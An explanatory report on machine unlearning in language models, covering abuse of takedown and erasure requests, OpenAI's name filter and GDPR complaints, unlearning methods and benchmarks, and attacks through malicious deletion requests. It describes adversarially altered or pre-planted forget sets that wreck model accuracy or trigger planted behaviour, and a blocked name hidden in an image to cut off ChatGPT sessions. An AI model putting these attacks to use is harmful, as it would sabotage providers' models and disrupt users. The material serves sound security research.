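*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examined a random sample from more than 108 million removal requests, most of them automated and sent to Google's web search. About one in 25 targeted material that plainly did not match the copyrighted work. Nearly 30% were open to some doubt, for instance because the material might have been fair use. Most of these defects look like the result of careless automation, so the figures measure poor quality rather than fraud. Online services also told the researchers in interviews that users rarely send counter-notices.

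*Efficient Process or "Chilling Effects"?* (Urban and Quilter, 2006) found that 57% of the copyright notices asking Google to remove search links came from businesses targeting apparent competitors. A business can have a valid claim against a competitor, but it also has a commercial motive to exaggerate a weak one.

In a lawsuit filed in November 2023, Google alleged that a group based in Vietnam used at least 65 accounts to send thousands of fraudulent copyright notices against more than 117,000 web addresses. According to the complaint, many of these addresses belonged to rival sellers of printed T-shirts, and the group sometimes posed as well-known companies. Google said it had removed many of the links before it discovered the scheme.

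Others use copyright notices to hide news. Tewari (2022), writing for Lumen, an archive of takedown requests, described almost 34,000 notices that appeared to be part of one organised effort. The senders copied a critical article onto a throwaway website, backdated the copy, and then reported the original as the infringement. In February 2023 the journalists' network Forbidden Stories reported, based on some 50,000 leaked documents, that the Spanish reputation firm Eliminalia had used false copyright complaints, among other methods, to hide reporting about its clients.

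Copyright removal forms open to the public attract more abuse than restricted ones. In its transparency report for the first half of 2021, YouTube classed more than 8% of the videos targeted through its public form as subjects of abusive requests, over 30 times the rate for the tools it reserves for vetted copyright owners.

### Applying this record to AI models

Backdating would work just as well against an AI provider. A stranger could copy Weiss's posts to a new website, date them a year before hers, and ask the provider to remove them as his own work. The text would pass a membership check, so the provider would have to establish who wrote it, which search engines failed to do.

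Copyright claims would also let an attacker target text that isn't personal data. For example, a company that has published thousands of pages about a medical condition owns their text. Copyright protects the wording and not the facts, so the provider would have no legal duty to make its model forget the condition. But an unlearning procedure may remove the facts along with the wording, given the overlap between subjects that Li and colleagues found inside language models.

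A model provider does not face the same pressure to act first, because it has no immunity to lose by taking a month to investigate. A company could recreate that pressure by promising to process every notice quickly, but it would lack a remedy that hosts have. A host can restore a wrongly removed file within days. A provider could undo a wrongful change only if it had kept the earlier weights and someone noticed the error, and there would be no uploader to notice a missing file and complain.

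Suing is a poor way to sabotage a model. GEMA had to produce contracts with lyricists and publishers, prove what the models had memorised, and argue the case against OpenAI's lawyers. OpenAI accused GEMA of abusing its rights. The court rejected this because GEMA was doing the job the law gives it, but confirmed that nobody may rely on a legal right fraudulently or abusively. A provider facing a malicious claim could use the same defence. Even a claimant who won would get an order like the one against OpenAI, which lets the provider decide how to comply and doesn't require it to put an outsider's files into an unlearning procedure.

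## What do AI companies do now when someone asks for erasure?

OpenAI publicly offers to delete a user's chats, exclude them from future training, and consider keeping information about a person out of ChatGPT's answers. A saboteur would need OpenAI to change a trained model's weights. It does not publicly offer to do this for an individual, though it could do so without announcing it. The company has blocked a few people's names with a filter outside the model, and that was enough to let strangers interrupt other users' sessions. Anthropic, Google and Meta may handle requests differently.

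### What OpenAI offers

| Request to OpenAI | What the company offers | Effect on the current model's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Delete my chats or account | Removal from its systems within 30 days, with exceptions | None |
| Stop training on my chats | An opt-out | None, because it affects only later training |
| Remove my personal data from ChatGPT's responses | A case-by-case decision | None mentioned |
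| Correct or remove a false statement about me | A decision based on the law and "the technical capabilities of our models" | None mentioned |

OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) sets out the exceptions for chats. The company may keep deleted material for security or legal reasons, including content that led to a ban, and it keeps a record of each erasure request to show that it complied. Deletion also does not cover chats that OpenAI has already de-identified and separated from the user's account, which it may do if the user lets it train on them. So if an attacker planted material through ordinary conversations and later wanted some of it removed, deleting those conversations might not take it out of the training data.

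Courts can override the 30-day limit. In The New York Times's copyright lawsuit, a US judge made OpenAI preserve ChatGPT output it would otherwise have deleted, even from private chats. Willison (2025) reports in *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* that the judge ended this requirement in October 2025. The logs already saved stayed accessible, and OpenAI still had to keep data from accounts the newspaper had flagged.

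Deleting an account does nothing about what ChatGPT tells other people. For that there is a separate form, with instructions in OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*. Requesters do not need an account. They must supply:

- the personal details that appear in ChatGPT's responses
- links to chats that contain them
- detailed reasons for removal
- proof of identity
- a contact email address

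OpenAI then weighs the person's privacy against freedom of expression and the public interest. Clara Weiss, the retired nurse, would have a good case because she is a private individual and the details concern her health. But she published them herself, which would count against her.

OpenAI's form gives a dishonest requester much less control over what the model forgets than the laboratory attacks assume. It asks for evidence of what ChatGPT says, not for a "forget set" of documents the model should forget. OpenAI promises only to stop the information from appearing in responses and doesn't explain how. An output filter would do that, although the CNIL does not always accept one.

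The form may be more useful to someone who wants to hide true information. OpenAI judges accuracy from the evidence the requester sends and states that it "cannot independently investigate disputed facts". A reputation firm could exploit this by sending misleading evidence, much as Eliminalia used false copyright complaints against news articles. OpenAI would still consider whether the public has a legitimate interest in the information, which should protect most reporting on prominent people.

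### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not produce the name "David Mayer". It displayed an error message and ended the chat instead. People on Reddit and other social media soon found five more names with the same effect.

| Name | Who he is | Known link to a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood | Australian mayor | Threatened to sue in 2023 after ChatGPT falsely claimed that he had gone to prison for bribery |
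| Guido Scorza | Italian regulator | Publicised his own GDPR request to OpenAI |
| Jonathan Turley | US law professor | Wrote in 2023 that ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment claim against him, but did not sue |
| Jonathan Zittrain | Harvard law professor | None; he never objected |
| David Faber | US television anchor | None known |
| David Mayer | A name that many people share | None known; OpenAI called the block a mistake |

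The block was almost certainly an output filter, because a change to the model's weights would not explain when the error appeared. In an Atlantic essay reprinted by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), Zittrain wrote that ChatGPT sometimes stopped partway through his name, yet carried on normally if the name included his middle initial. 404 Media found that asking ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left also triggered the error. According to Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024), the names caused no trouble in OpenAI's service for software developers.

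At first, an OpenAI spokesman told The New York Times only that ChatGPT may withhold information about people to protect their privacy, and that a tool had flagged David Mayer in error (the article also ran in Deccan Herald as *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?*). The company later told Zittrain that it filtered a tiny number of names, either because of privacy requests or because ChatGPT persistently made up falsehoods about the person. The filter dated from early 2023, soon after ChatGPT's launch. OpenAI had included Zittrain's own name because it spot-checked what ChatGPT said about several professors and disliked the results.

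Journalists disagreed about whether the filter's origin was known. Ars Technica traced it to Hood, whose dispute ended in April 2023 when OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements about him. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* replied that this was still speculation. OpenAI's answers to Zittrain support Ars Technica's account of the filter's general purpose, but they explain only the blocks on Zittrain's and Mayer's names. Scorza's request is a plausible cause of his block, but OpenAI has not confirmed it. A legal dispute did not automatically lead to a block. When Ars Technica tested the name of Mark Walters, who had sued OpenAI for defamation, ChatGPT answered normally.

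The filter gave outsiders a way to interrupt other people's sessions. Riley Goodside, an engineer at the AI company Scale AI, put "David Mayer" in barely legible type inside a picture of a mathematical equation. The live version of ChatGPT stopped when it processed the picture, and a user who had not spotted the name would not have known why. Ars Technica pointed out that website owners might also add a blocked name to their pages to keep ChatGPT from reading them, but this was only a suggestion.

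If Scorza's request did cause his block, one person's use of a privacy right gave everyone else a phrase that could shut down a chat. The harm was small because it affected one conversation at a time and did not make ChatGPT more willing to help with something dangerous. OpenAI could also reverse a block by taking the name off its list, as it did with David Mayer's in early December 2024. But the blocks also got in the way of ordinary uses. A teacher with a pupil called David Mayer, for example, could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. The episode also supports the CNIL's objection to blacklists, because users worked out within days who was on this one.

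The people on the list had little say in being blocked. In *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, Turley (2024) complained that OpenAI had dealt with its error by erasing him and had never contacted him. OpenAI told Zittrain that it intended to build something more refined, but MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative campaign group, still got the error message when it asked about Turley in April 2025. It is unclear whether any of the blocks remain in December 2026. OpenAI now asks people on its form which details to remove. This suggests that the company no longer has to choose between repeating a falsehood and refusing to mention the person.

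### How other organisations handle erasure

The EDPB's *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026) describes how organisations handle erasure requests, though its main text does not discuss AI models. During 2025, 32 European regulators used a common questionnaire, nine in formal investigations and the rest to gather facts. They contacted 7,943 controllers and received 764 replies, more than half from public bodies. Each regulator chose whom to contact, and answering was often voluntary, so the sample does not represent European organisations as a whole. Most respondents had received no erasure requests in the previous two years.

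The authorities found seven recurring problems:

1. Controllers had no written, up-to-date procedure for requests.
2. They trained their staff too little.
3. They told people too little about the right and how to use it.
4. They misapplied the exceptions, or were unsure when these applied.
5. They struggled to decide how long to keep data.
6. They had no consistent way of deleting data from back-ups.
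7. They anonymised data as a substitute for deleting it, and often did so badly.

Almost two thirds of the authorities rated compliance as "average". The board's recommendations mostly aim to make erasure more reliable and consistent, and none deals with requests made in bad faith. Some of the findings are still relevant to such requests. Controllers tended either to reject very few requests or to reject more than half. The authorities that took enforcement action thought the refusals were generally justified, but a controller that approves nearly everything would be easier for a saboteur to exploit. Some controllers send their own staff fake requests to check whether they follow the procedure, a practice the EDPB commends. An AI company could include simulated malicious requests in such tests.

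The board accepts that editing a back-up may be unwise, but expects the controller to keep track of erasure requests and apply them again if it restores the old data. An AI provider would face a similar problem if it found that an unlearning request had damaged its model and went back to the earlier weights. This would also bring back the data of everyone whose honest request it had granted in the meantime, and the provider would have to process those requests again.

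The board's concern about weak anonymisation applies more directly to AI companies. Some controllers only masked part of the data or replaced names with codes, which does not count as deletion under the GDPR. Whether OpenAI's exception for de-identified chats satisfies the GDPR therefore depends on how thoroughly it de-identifies them, and its privacy policy gives no technical details.

### Complaints that ask for a changed model

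In April 2024 noyb, a Vienna privacy group, complained to the Austrian data protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to The Star's *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024), noyb said OpenAI had refused to correct or erase the date on the grounds that correction was not possible. Heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports that the company said it could only block certain prompts.

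noyb filed a second complaint, this time in Norway, in March 2025. Arve Hjalmar Holmen had discovered that ChatGPT described him as a murderer who had killed two of his sons and received a 21-year sentence, as reported in the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*. None of it was true. noyb (2025) argued that OpenAI had broken the GDPR's rule that personal data must be accurate.

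In its complaint, noyb asks the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune its model so that it stops producing inaccurate results. This goes further than a filter because fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on selected examples, changes the model's weights. If the regulator agreed, a complaint about one person would change a model that millions of people use.

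Such an order would still be of little use to a saboteur, who would first have to persuade a regulator. ChatGPT made up the murders, so there may be no document for OpenAI to remove, and OpenAI would presumably choose the examples for the extra training. The risk would be greater if regulators made fine-tuning a standard remedy and providers set up a routine process for it. Outsiders could then have a regular way to trigger changes to the weights, and the safety of the process would depend on how much of their material the provider used.

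Neither complaint has produced a known decision. noyb's log of the birthday case, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, shows that the complaint went to a complaint-handling unit at Ireland's Data Protection Commission in January 2025 and was still pending late that year. The Commission is also leading on Holmen's complaint, which was still pending in November 2026, 20 months after noyb filed it. Either case could end without a ruling. The Data Protection Commission (2025) closed another complaint against OpenAI, filed in the Netherlands in October 2023, through an amicable settlement. The Commission told the EDPB that it resolves most complaints this way.

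ChatGPT has stopped calling Holmen a murderer. According to heise online, noyb attributes this to the chatbot now searching the internet when someone asks about him. If so, the weights of the model that produced the false story may still encode the tendency to invent it.

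## How does machine unlearning remove data from a trained model?

If a regulator ordered OpenAI to change its model, as noyb has asked, the company could try exact or approximate unlearning. Exact unlearning relies on retraining, and it takes less computation than starting over only if the provider organised the original training for it. Approximate unlearning works on a finished model and takes far less computation. In recent tests, however, the common approximate methods left some of the knowledge in place, damaged the model's other abilities, or did both.

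### The standard of success

Training software draws examples in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different weights. Even if unlearning works, the model therefore won't have the same weights as one retrained without the forget set. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran et al., 2019) instead compares the distributions of models that the two processes could produce. Suppose a provider trains many models on all its data and then removes Clara Weiss's forty blog posts from each. It also trains many models without the posts. Unlearning is exact if the two groups have the same statistical distribution. Nobody can confirm this by inspecting a single set of weights, so the evidence has to come from the unlearning procedure.

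Fully retraining a large language model is usually too expensive, even just to produce a model for comparison. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes a looser goal: the model should no longer memorise the forget set and should preserve everything else. Researchers can still apply the strict standard on a small scale. The popular benchmark TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) contains 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. Researchers train a model further on all 200, unlearn some of them, and compare the result with a copy that only learned about the others. Because the authors are invented, the model cannot have learned the facts anywhere else.

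### Exact unlearning with SISA

A provider cannot simply subtract what Weiss's posts contributed. Each training update builds on all the earlier ones, so her posts influenced every update that came after them. Bourtoule and colleagues designed SISA to confine that influence to a small part of the system. The letters stand for its four features:

1. **Sharded.** The provider divides the training data into separate parts, called shards, and puts each item in only one.
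2. **Isolated.** It trains a separate model on each shard, and these models exchange no information.
3. **Sliced.** It feeds each model its shard in slices, saving a copy of the weights before adding each new slice.
4. **Aggregated.** To answer a question, it combines the predictions of all the models, for example by majority vote.

To remove an item, the provider retrains only the model whose shard contained it, starting from the last copy saved before that item's slice.

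Suppose there are 20 equal shards, and 10 requests, each for a single item, fall on them at random. A given shard escapes one request with probability 19/20, or 0.95, and escapes all ten with probability 0.95^10, which is about 0.60. Each shard therefore has about a 40% chance of needing retraining, and the expected number to retrain is

20 × (1 − 0.95^10) ≈ 8

The provider does about 40% of the work of retraining from scratch. If it handled the requests one at a time, it would retrain a shard ten times, so processing them together saves some work. Slicing also reduces the expected retraining of a shard, by at most a third for a single request at a random position.

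The savings shrink quickly as requests accumulate. By the same formula, 60 requests would mean retraining about 19 of the 20 shards. Bourtoule and colleagues likewise found that SISA is no longer faster than full retraining once there are more than about three requests per shard. One person's request can also affect many shards. If Weiss's forty posts were scattered at random, removing them would mean retraining about 17 of the 20. Keeping each person's material together would reduce the retraining, but providers often don't know who wrote the data they scraped.

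SISA can also make the model less accurate, because each part learns from less data. With 20 shards and 50 slices, it was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on a dataset of shopping records and 2.45 times as fast on photographs of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on each. On ImageNet, a harder test with over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, it was only 1.36 times as fast, and the share of photographs whose correct label was among the model's top five guesses fell by 19.45 percentage points. Starting from a model already trained on public data greatly reduced this kind of loss, but that does not help anyone whose data is in the starting model.

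A provider cannot apply SISA to a model it has already finished training, which is the main obstacle for today's chatbots. Qiu and colleagues report that researchers have mostly used methods like SISA when adapting an existing language model to a new task, sometimes retraining only small added components. Using them at that stage would not help Weiss if the provider collected her blog for pre-training.

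According to *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021), the basic version of SISA is guaranteed to be exact only if people choose what to delete without reacting to the models the provider has released. The paper's method selects the shards independently of one another so that a guarantee also holds when people do react.

### Gradient ascent and the retain loss

Most methods for language models train the finished model a little further. The simplest is gradient ascent. Ordinary training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss, a number that is high when the model gives a low probability to the text it is learning. Gradient ascent instead adjusts the weights to increase the loss on the forget set.

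Write p_θ(y | x) for the probability that a model with weights θ gives to the text y after the prompt x. Gradient ascent adjusts θ to make this quantity as small as possible:

L_GA(θ) = E_F[log p_θ(y | x)]

E_F is the average over all examples in the forget set F. A lower probability has a lower logarithm, so minimising L_GA makes the unwanted text less likely.

Nothing in this formula protects the model's other knowledge. Developers therefore usually add a retain loss, which is the ordinary training loss on the retain set R:

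L(θ) = L_GA(θ) + λ × E_R[−log p_θ(y | x)]

E_R is the average over R, and λ (lambda), which is zero or greater, sets how much weight to give to preservation. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) also describes a variant that penalises the model if its predictions on R drift from the original model's.

Gradient ascent on its own tends to wreck the model. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Negative Preference Optimization* that general ability quickly fell to zero and the answers turned to gibberish. This happens partly because L_GA uses a logarithm, so cutting a probability from 1% to 0.1% lowers L_GA by as much as cutting it from 10% to 1%. L_GA also has no minimum, so the weights keep changing long after the model has stopped producing the text.

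This overshoot also defeats the purpose of unlearning, because a model that had never read about an author would probably guess something plausible but wrong rather than answer in gibberish. Stopping early can help, but Zhang and colleagues found no consistent pattern in when to stop.

### Negative preference optimisation

Their alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), borrows from a common way of training chatbots, in which the model learns from pairs of answers that people have marked as better and worse. NPO treats the forget set as a collection of worse answers and needs no better ones. It minimises

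L_NPO(θ) = (2/β) × E_F[log(1 + r^β)], where r = p_θ(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)

Here p_ref is the probability that the original model assigned to the same text, so the ratio r starts at 1 and falls as the model forgets. The developer chooses β (beta), a positive number that controls how quickly the pressure to forget fades.

Unlike L_GA, this loss has a floor. As r approaches zero, so does the logarithm, and there is almost nothing left to gain from pushing further. For each example, the adjustment to the weights is the one that gradient ascent would make, multiplied by

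w = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start of unlearning, w is 1 and NPO does the same thing as gradient ascent. With β = 1, w falls to about 0.18 once the text is a tenth as likely as before, and to about 0.02 once it is a hundredth as likely. Examples that the model has already forgotten therefore have little further effect. A smaller β makes w fall more slowly, and as β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

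Zhang and colleagues proved that in logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model, gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves them only in proportion to the logarithm of that number. The proof assumes certain conditions on the data. They also tried to make a language model forget 10% of the authors in TOFU. Of the methods they tested, only NPO with a retain loss made the model forget them to a meaningful degree and kept most of its ability.

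### Subtracting a task vector

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, take a less direct route. They first train a copy of the model on more of what it should forget, record how the weights changed, and then move the original weights in the opposite direction:

τ = θ_ft − θ_0

θ_new = θ_0 − ατ

θ_0 stands for the original weights and θ_ft for the weights after the extra training. Their difference, τ (tau), is the task vector. The number α (alpha) sets how much of it to subtract, and θ_new is the result.

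In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on toxic online comments. They then subtracted the resulting change in its weights, called the task vector, from the original model's weights. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on ordinary text rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word. Gradient ascent eliminated the toxic outputs, but it raised perplexity above ten billion, which made the model useless.

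Subtracting too much causes general damage here as well. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) tested image classifiers with task vectors transferred from other models. At α = 0.5, accuracy fell by 23.0 points on the unwanted task and by 1.0 and 1.7 points on two control tests. At α = 1, it fell by 35.2 points on the unwanted task and by 4.5 and 6.7 on the controls. At higher values, accuracy on the unwanted task and the controls fell together. These experiments removed whole skills or habits, so they provide little evidence about whether subtraction could remove one person's blog.

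### Why removal affects other behaviour

Because a model's knowledge, language and refusals share the same weights, removing one thing can disturb another. Most of the words in Weiss's posts, for example, are ordinary English, so a method that makes every word in them less likely also suppresses language the model needs elsewhere. Some newer methods therefore aim mainly at the words that carry the private information. Even these may disturb what the model knows about other patients' illnesses, because it may represent those illnesses in much the same way as Weiss's. Li and colleagues found such overlaps between apparently unrelated subjects.

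The damage builds up when requests arrive one after another. In *FIT to Forget*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) used gradient ascent on Llama-3-8B, a model with eight billion weights. A single removal had little effect on the model's performance on material it was supposed to keep, but that performance dropped sharply after 25 consecutive requests. One cause is similarity between requests. If a hundred patients ask a provider to remove their stories, each removal suppresses the same medical and everyday words, until the model hardly uses them. The other causes are unstable updates and the drift of the weights away from their original values.

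Part of this loss of ability comes from removing data in sequence. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) compared removing several sets of data in succession with removing each from a fresh copy of the model. For a similar amount of forgetting, successive removals reduced the model's ability more, and the loss per removal grew. In *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026), four requests involving news articles made a model lose 37.1% of the knowledge it should have kept when using SimNPO, a version of NPO that doesn't use the original model's probabilities. Adding a term that separates the forget set from other material inside the model cut this loss to 3.0%, but forgetting then became weaker with each request.

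Xu and colleagues' own method for handling repeated requests skips passages that repeat earlier ones, uses gentler techniques for text on which the model relies heavily, and changes only the most relevant layers of the network. They tested it on up to 300 consecutive requests and report that the model still did well on standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge, though the requests were synthetic text. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) tested two other existing methods designed for repeated requests and found that neither maintained both forgetting and the model's abilities as requests accumulated.

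A simpler precaution is to process requests in batches, as the CNIL suggests for retraining. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) points out that errors too small to matter in one round can add up over several. A provider that unlearned once a month would still go through twelve rounds a year, so errors could build up unless it started each round from the original weights and removed all the data requested so far.

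### The order of earlier training

The effects of a removal also depend on the order in which the model learned its material. Yu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* that this prevents an important class of methods from meeting the standard of success. That standard, "retrain equivalence", requires the average squared difference between the unlearned and retrained models' predictions on test data to be no more than a small tolerance, ε (epsilon). Their result concerns "local" methods, which calculate changes to the weights using only the forget set. Gradient ascent and NPO are local if the developer adds no retain loss.

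Their proof uses linear regression, a simple model that predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs, with so many weights that different settings can fit the data equally well. Two such models learn from the same two datasets, A and B, but one starts with A and the other with B. At each stage, training also keeps the weights close to where the previous stage left them, so the two models end up with different weights. Gradient ascent then removes the same forget set from both. Let d_t be the average squared difference between the two models' predictions after t steps. From some step onwards,

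d_t ≥ c(1 + ρ)^(2t)

where c and ρ (rho) are positive numbers that do not depend on t. The gap between the models therefore grows exponentially. Ordinary training on the forget set would bring their predictions about it closer together, and running that training in reverse magnifies whatever difference there was at the start.

If both models were within ε of the same retrained model, they could differ by at most 4ε. Their difference eventually exceeds any such limit, so at least one of them must be more than ε from the retrained model.

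To see whether language models behave similarly, Yu and colleagues trained five Llama and Qwen models, with about 1 to 14 billion weights, in four stages. The stages taught the models to follow instructions, recall facts about TOFU's invented authors, do mathematics, and refuse unsafe requests. They made four versions of each model, with the refusal stage first, second, third or last and the other stages in the same order. They then used gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO to unlearn the refusals.

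The versions diverged within a few steps. The effect on a model's accuracy in mathematics varied by more than 20% depending on the order of training, although mathematics was unrelated to the forget set. Forgetting was usually slowest when the model had just learned the material. In the eight-billion-weight Llama model, for example, gradient ascent reduced the average log probability of a refusal by 14.9 if refusals had come first in training, but by only 2.9 if they had come last.

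Training order also affected how thorough the unlearning was. In a separate experiment, the researchers taught a smaller Llama model two wordings of the same answers and then used unlearning to remove one of them. The other wording survived in four of the six training orders they tried.

The word "impossibility" in the title is broader than the result. The theorem covers gradient ascent in linear models, and the evidence about language models is experimental. Yu and colleagues also exclude methods like SISA that prepare for removal during training, methods with formal guarantees under stronger assumptions, and methods that use the retain set, as many practical ones do.

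The proof also assumes that both training orders have the same retrained model as their target. The theorem does not rule out that a provider, which knows how it trained its own model, could aim for the result of retraining in the same order. A company that adapts someone else's model may not know how it was trained, so the finding is a good reason for it to test each edited model directly, even if the same method worked well on another.

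### How well do current methods work?

Recent benchmarks measure how much a model forgets and what else it loses, using forget sets that researchers compiled in good faith. Common methods rarely do well on both measures, and their ranking changes from test to test.

*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027) compared twelve methods for removing hazardous biological knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Two of them were negative preference optimization (NPO) and representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). RMU scrambles the model's internal representation of the unwanted material by steering it towards random values. The two methods looked about equally successful on multiple-choice questions about the hazardous material, which the model answered correctly 28% of the time after NPO and 27% after RMU. Random guessing among four options would give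 25%.

NPO and RMU differed widely on other tests. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the model scored 46% after NPO and 60% after RMU. On open questions about the hazardous material, 70% of the original model's answers contained the correct information, compared with 16% after RMU and 2% after NPO. NPO's figure was lower partly because it had damaged the model's ability to write. The model answered one question by repeating a meaningless string of characters. Fan and colleagues judged that RMU struck the best balance overall.

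Results on TOFU are different. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) tested six methods on a smaller Llama model and found that NPO and two of its variants best balanced forgetting with preserving ability. RMU preserved a similar amount of ability but forgot less consistently as the forget set grew. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, ranked SimNPO first of eight methods but noted limitations in their ranking procedure. A provider should therefore be wary of choosing a method because it ranked first in one comparison. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, add that such tests can both overstate and understate how much a model has forgotten.

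Many tests use questions that name a person or subject. *ShadowBench* (2026) also measures associations that remain when the name is left out. In this table, the original model scores 100 on both measures.

| Model | Method | Indirect knowledge of the target (lower is better) | Check on other knowledge (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Gradient ascent | 58.4 | 76.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Gradient ascent with retain loss | 68.8 | 73.7 |
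| Qwen3-8B | NPO with retain loss | 64.9 | 75.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | Gradient ascent | 38.9 | 48.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | Gradient ascent with retain loss | 40 | 52 |
| Llama-3-8B | NPO with retain loss | 35 | 36.5 |

The Qwen model kept about three quarters of its other knowledge but also more than half of what it should have forgotten. The Llama model forgot more of what it should have, but it also lost about half or more of its other knowledge. A test using only direct questions would have missed much of this. After NPO, the Qwen model's answers to such questions overlapped far less with the correct text than before, which would have made the unlearning look successful.

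*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about six methods, including task vectors. On every model and benchmark tested, each method failed to do at least one of three things: remove the knowledge thoroughly, resist attempts to recover it, or preserve the model's abilities.

Results on TOFU are more encouraging. The review *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports that a method called UNLEARN passed the benchmark's test of forgetting for every size of forget set while keeping nearly all of the model's ability. But TOFU's fictional writers appear only in one small, tidy dataset, whereas information about a real person may be spread across many documents and mixed with other subjects.

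*Learning What to Forget* (2026) introduces a method that learns which words in the forget set matter most, and it combines forgetting and preservation in a single score. In the paper's main comparison, the method scored highest on both benchmarks, with 91.7 on TOFU, which uses fictional authors, but only 58.7 on RWKU, which tests whether models can forget famous people. The two tests used different models, so the gap is not entirely due to the people being real. Weiss would probably be easier to remove than a celebrity because far fewer documents mention her, but neither benchmark tests someone like her.

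## Can malicious deletion requests damage a model?

Malicious deletion requests have damaged models in laboratory experiments. Benchmarks such as TOFU assume that the forget set, the data to be unlearned, was chosen in good faith. Other researchers have tested forget sets that an attacker chose or altered to cause harm. Unlearning these sets made image classifiers perform worse than guessing, made language models fail on questions containing the word "please", and activated behaviour that the attacker had planted before training. The attacks differ mainly in how much control the requester has over what the provider deletes.

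### Files that were never in the training data

Unlearning procedures normally assume that the forget set comes from the training data. In *Unlearn and Burn*, Huang and colleagues tested what happens when it doesn't, using two image classifiers, one trained on ImageNet and the other on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories such as cats and trucks. Their attacker takes between 10 and 100 real training images and searches for barely visible changes that make unlearning them harm the model's performance on other images as much as possible. The provider then unlearns the altered images by gradient ascent, which for so few images means a single update to the weights.

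The paper measures the harm by comparing the attacked model with one that has unlearned the same number of unaltered images. The attacked model's accuracy on test photographs was up to 84.7 percentage points lower for CIFAR-10 and 88.7 points lower for ImageNet. In those worst cases, the model that unlearned unaltered images must have scored at least 84.7% and 88.7%, respectively.

| Dataset | Accuracy after an honest request | After the attack, attacker sees the weights | After the attack, weights hidden |
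|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | At least 84.7% | 3.6% | 8.5% or about 50% |
| ImageNet | At least 88.7% | 0.4% | 1.3% |

The last column has two figures for CIFAR-10 because the paper is inconsistent. The abstract gives 8.5%, but the largest drop in the detailed results is 38 points, which would leave the model right about half the time. These figures are also worst cases, taken from tests of many settings and several sets of images. With ten ImageNet images and visible weights, the largest drop was 78 points but the average was 35.

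Hiding the weights probably protects a provider more than the table suggests. Without them, an attacker would need the provider to rerun the unlearning procedure and reveal the model's errors for each trial version of the images. The attacker could instead prepare the images on their own model, which Huang and colleagues also tested. Ten images prepared on one CIFAR-10 model lowered another's accuracy on the data it was meant to keep by 48 points on average, but a hundred images lowered it by less than 4.

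Even with a retain loss, accuracy on the retained data still fell by about 90 points. But exact unlearning would defeat the attack, because the files named in the requests were never in the training data, and retraining without them would not change that data.

In *A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023) consider a requester who contributed training data but submits altered versions of it for deletion. They call the resulting damage over-unlearning. Suppose a model recognises 90% of dogs, and deleting a tenth of its original dog pictures would lower this to 88%. If requests using altered versions of the same pictures lower it to 80%, the model has over-unlearned.

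Hu and colleagues assume that the attacker sees only the probability the model assigns to each category, which some commercial services show. The attacker either mixes traces of another category into the pictures submitted for deletion or nudges them towards the point where the model is least sure of its answer. Hu and colleagues report that both strategies can reduce accuracy, although mixing did not work on every dataset. The attack may need many altered images, since they allowed up to 2,000 on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per category. They also assume that the company running the model does not hold the training data, so it cannot compare the submitted pictures with the originals.

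### Genuine data that does harm when deleted

A membership check requiring an exact match would stop both of these attacks. *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that passes such a check, because the attacker asks the provider to delete exactly what it trained on. Before training, the attacker contributes a few synthetic images, each of which condenses what many ordinary images would teach. These images help the model learn, so tools that look for harmful training data tend to class them as harmless. The attacker later requests their deletion, and when the provider tries to remove their influence, the model also loses much of what it learned from everyone else's data.

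In the main test, the attacker knew the whole training set through a corrupt developer and contributed 100 images to CIFAR-10, or 0.2% of the data. The model was 89.5% accurate before any deletion.

| Unlearning method | Accuracy after deleting ordinary images | Accuracy after deleting condensed images |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting the weight updates recorded during training | 86.0% | 10.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 89.4% | 69.8% |
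| Correction based on the slope of the loss | 89.3% | 67.4% |
| Correction that also uses the curvature of the loss | 89.6% | 57.5% |

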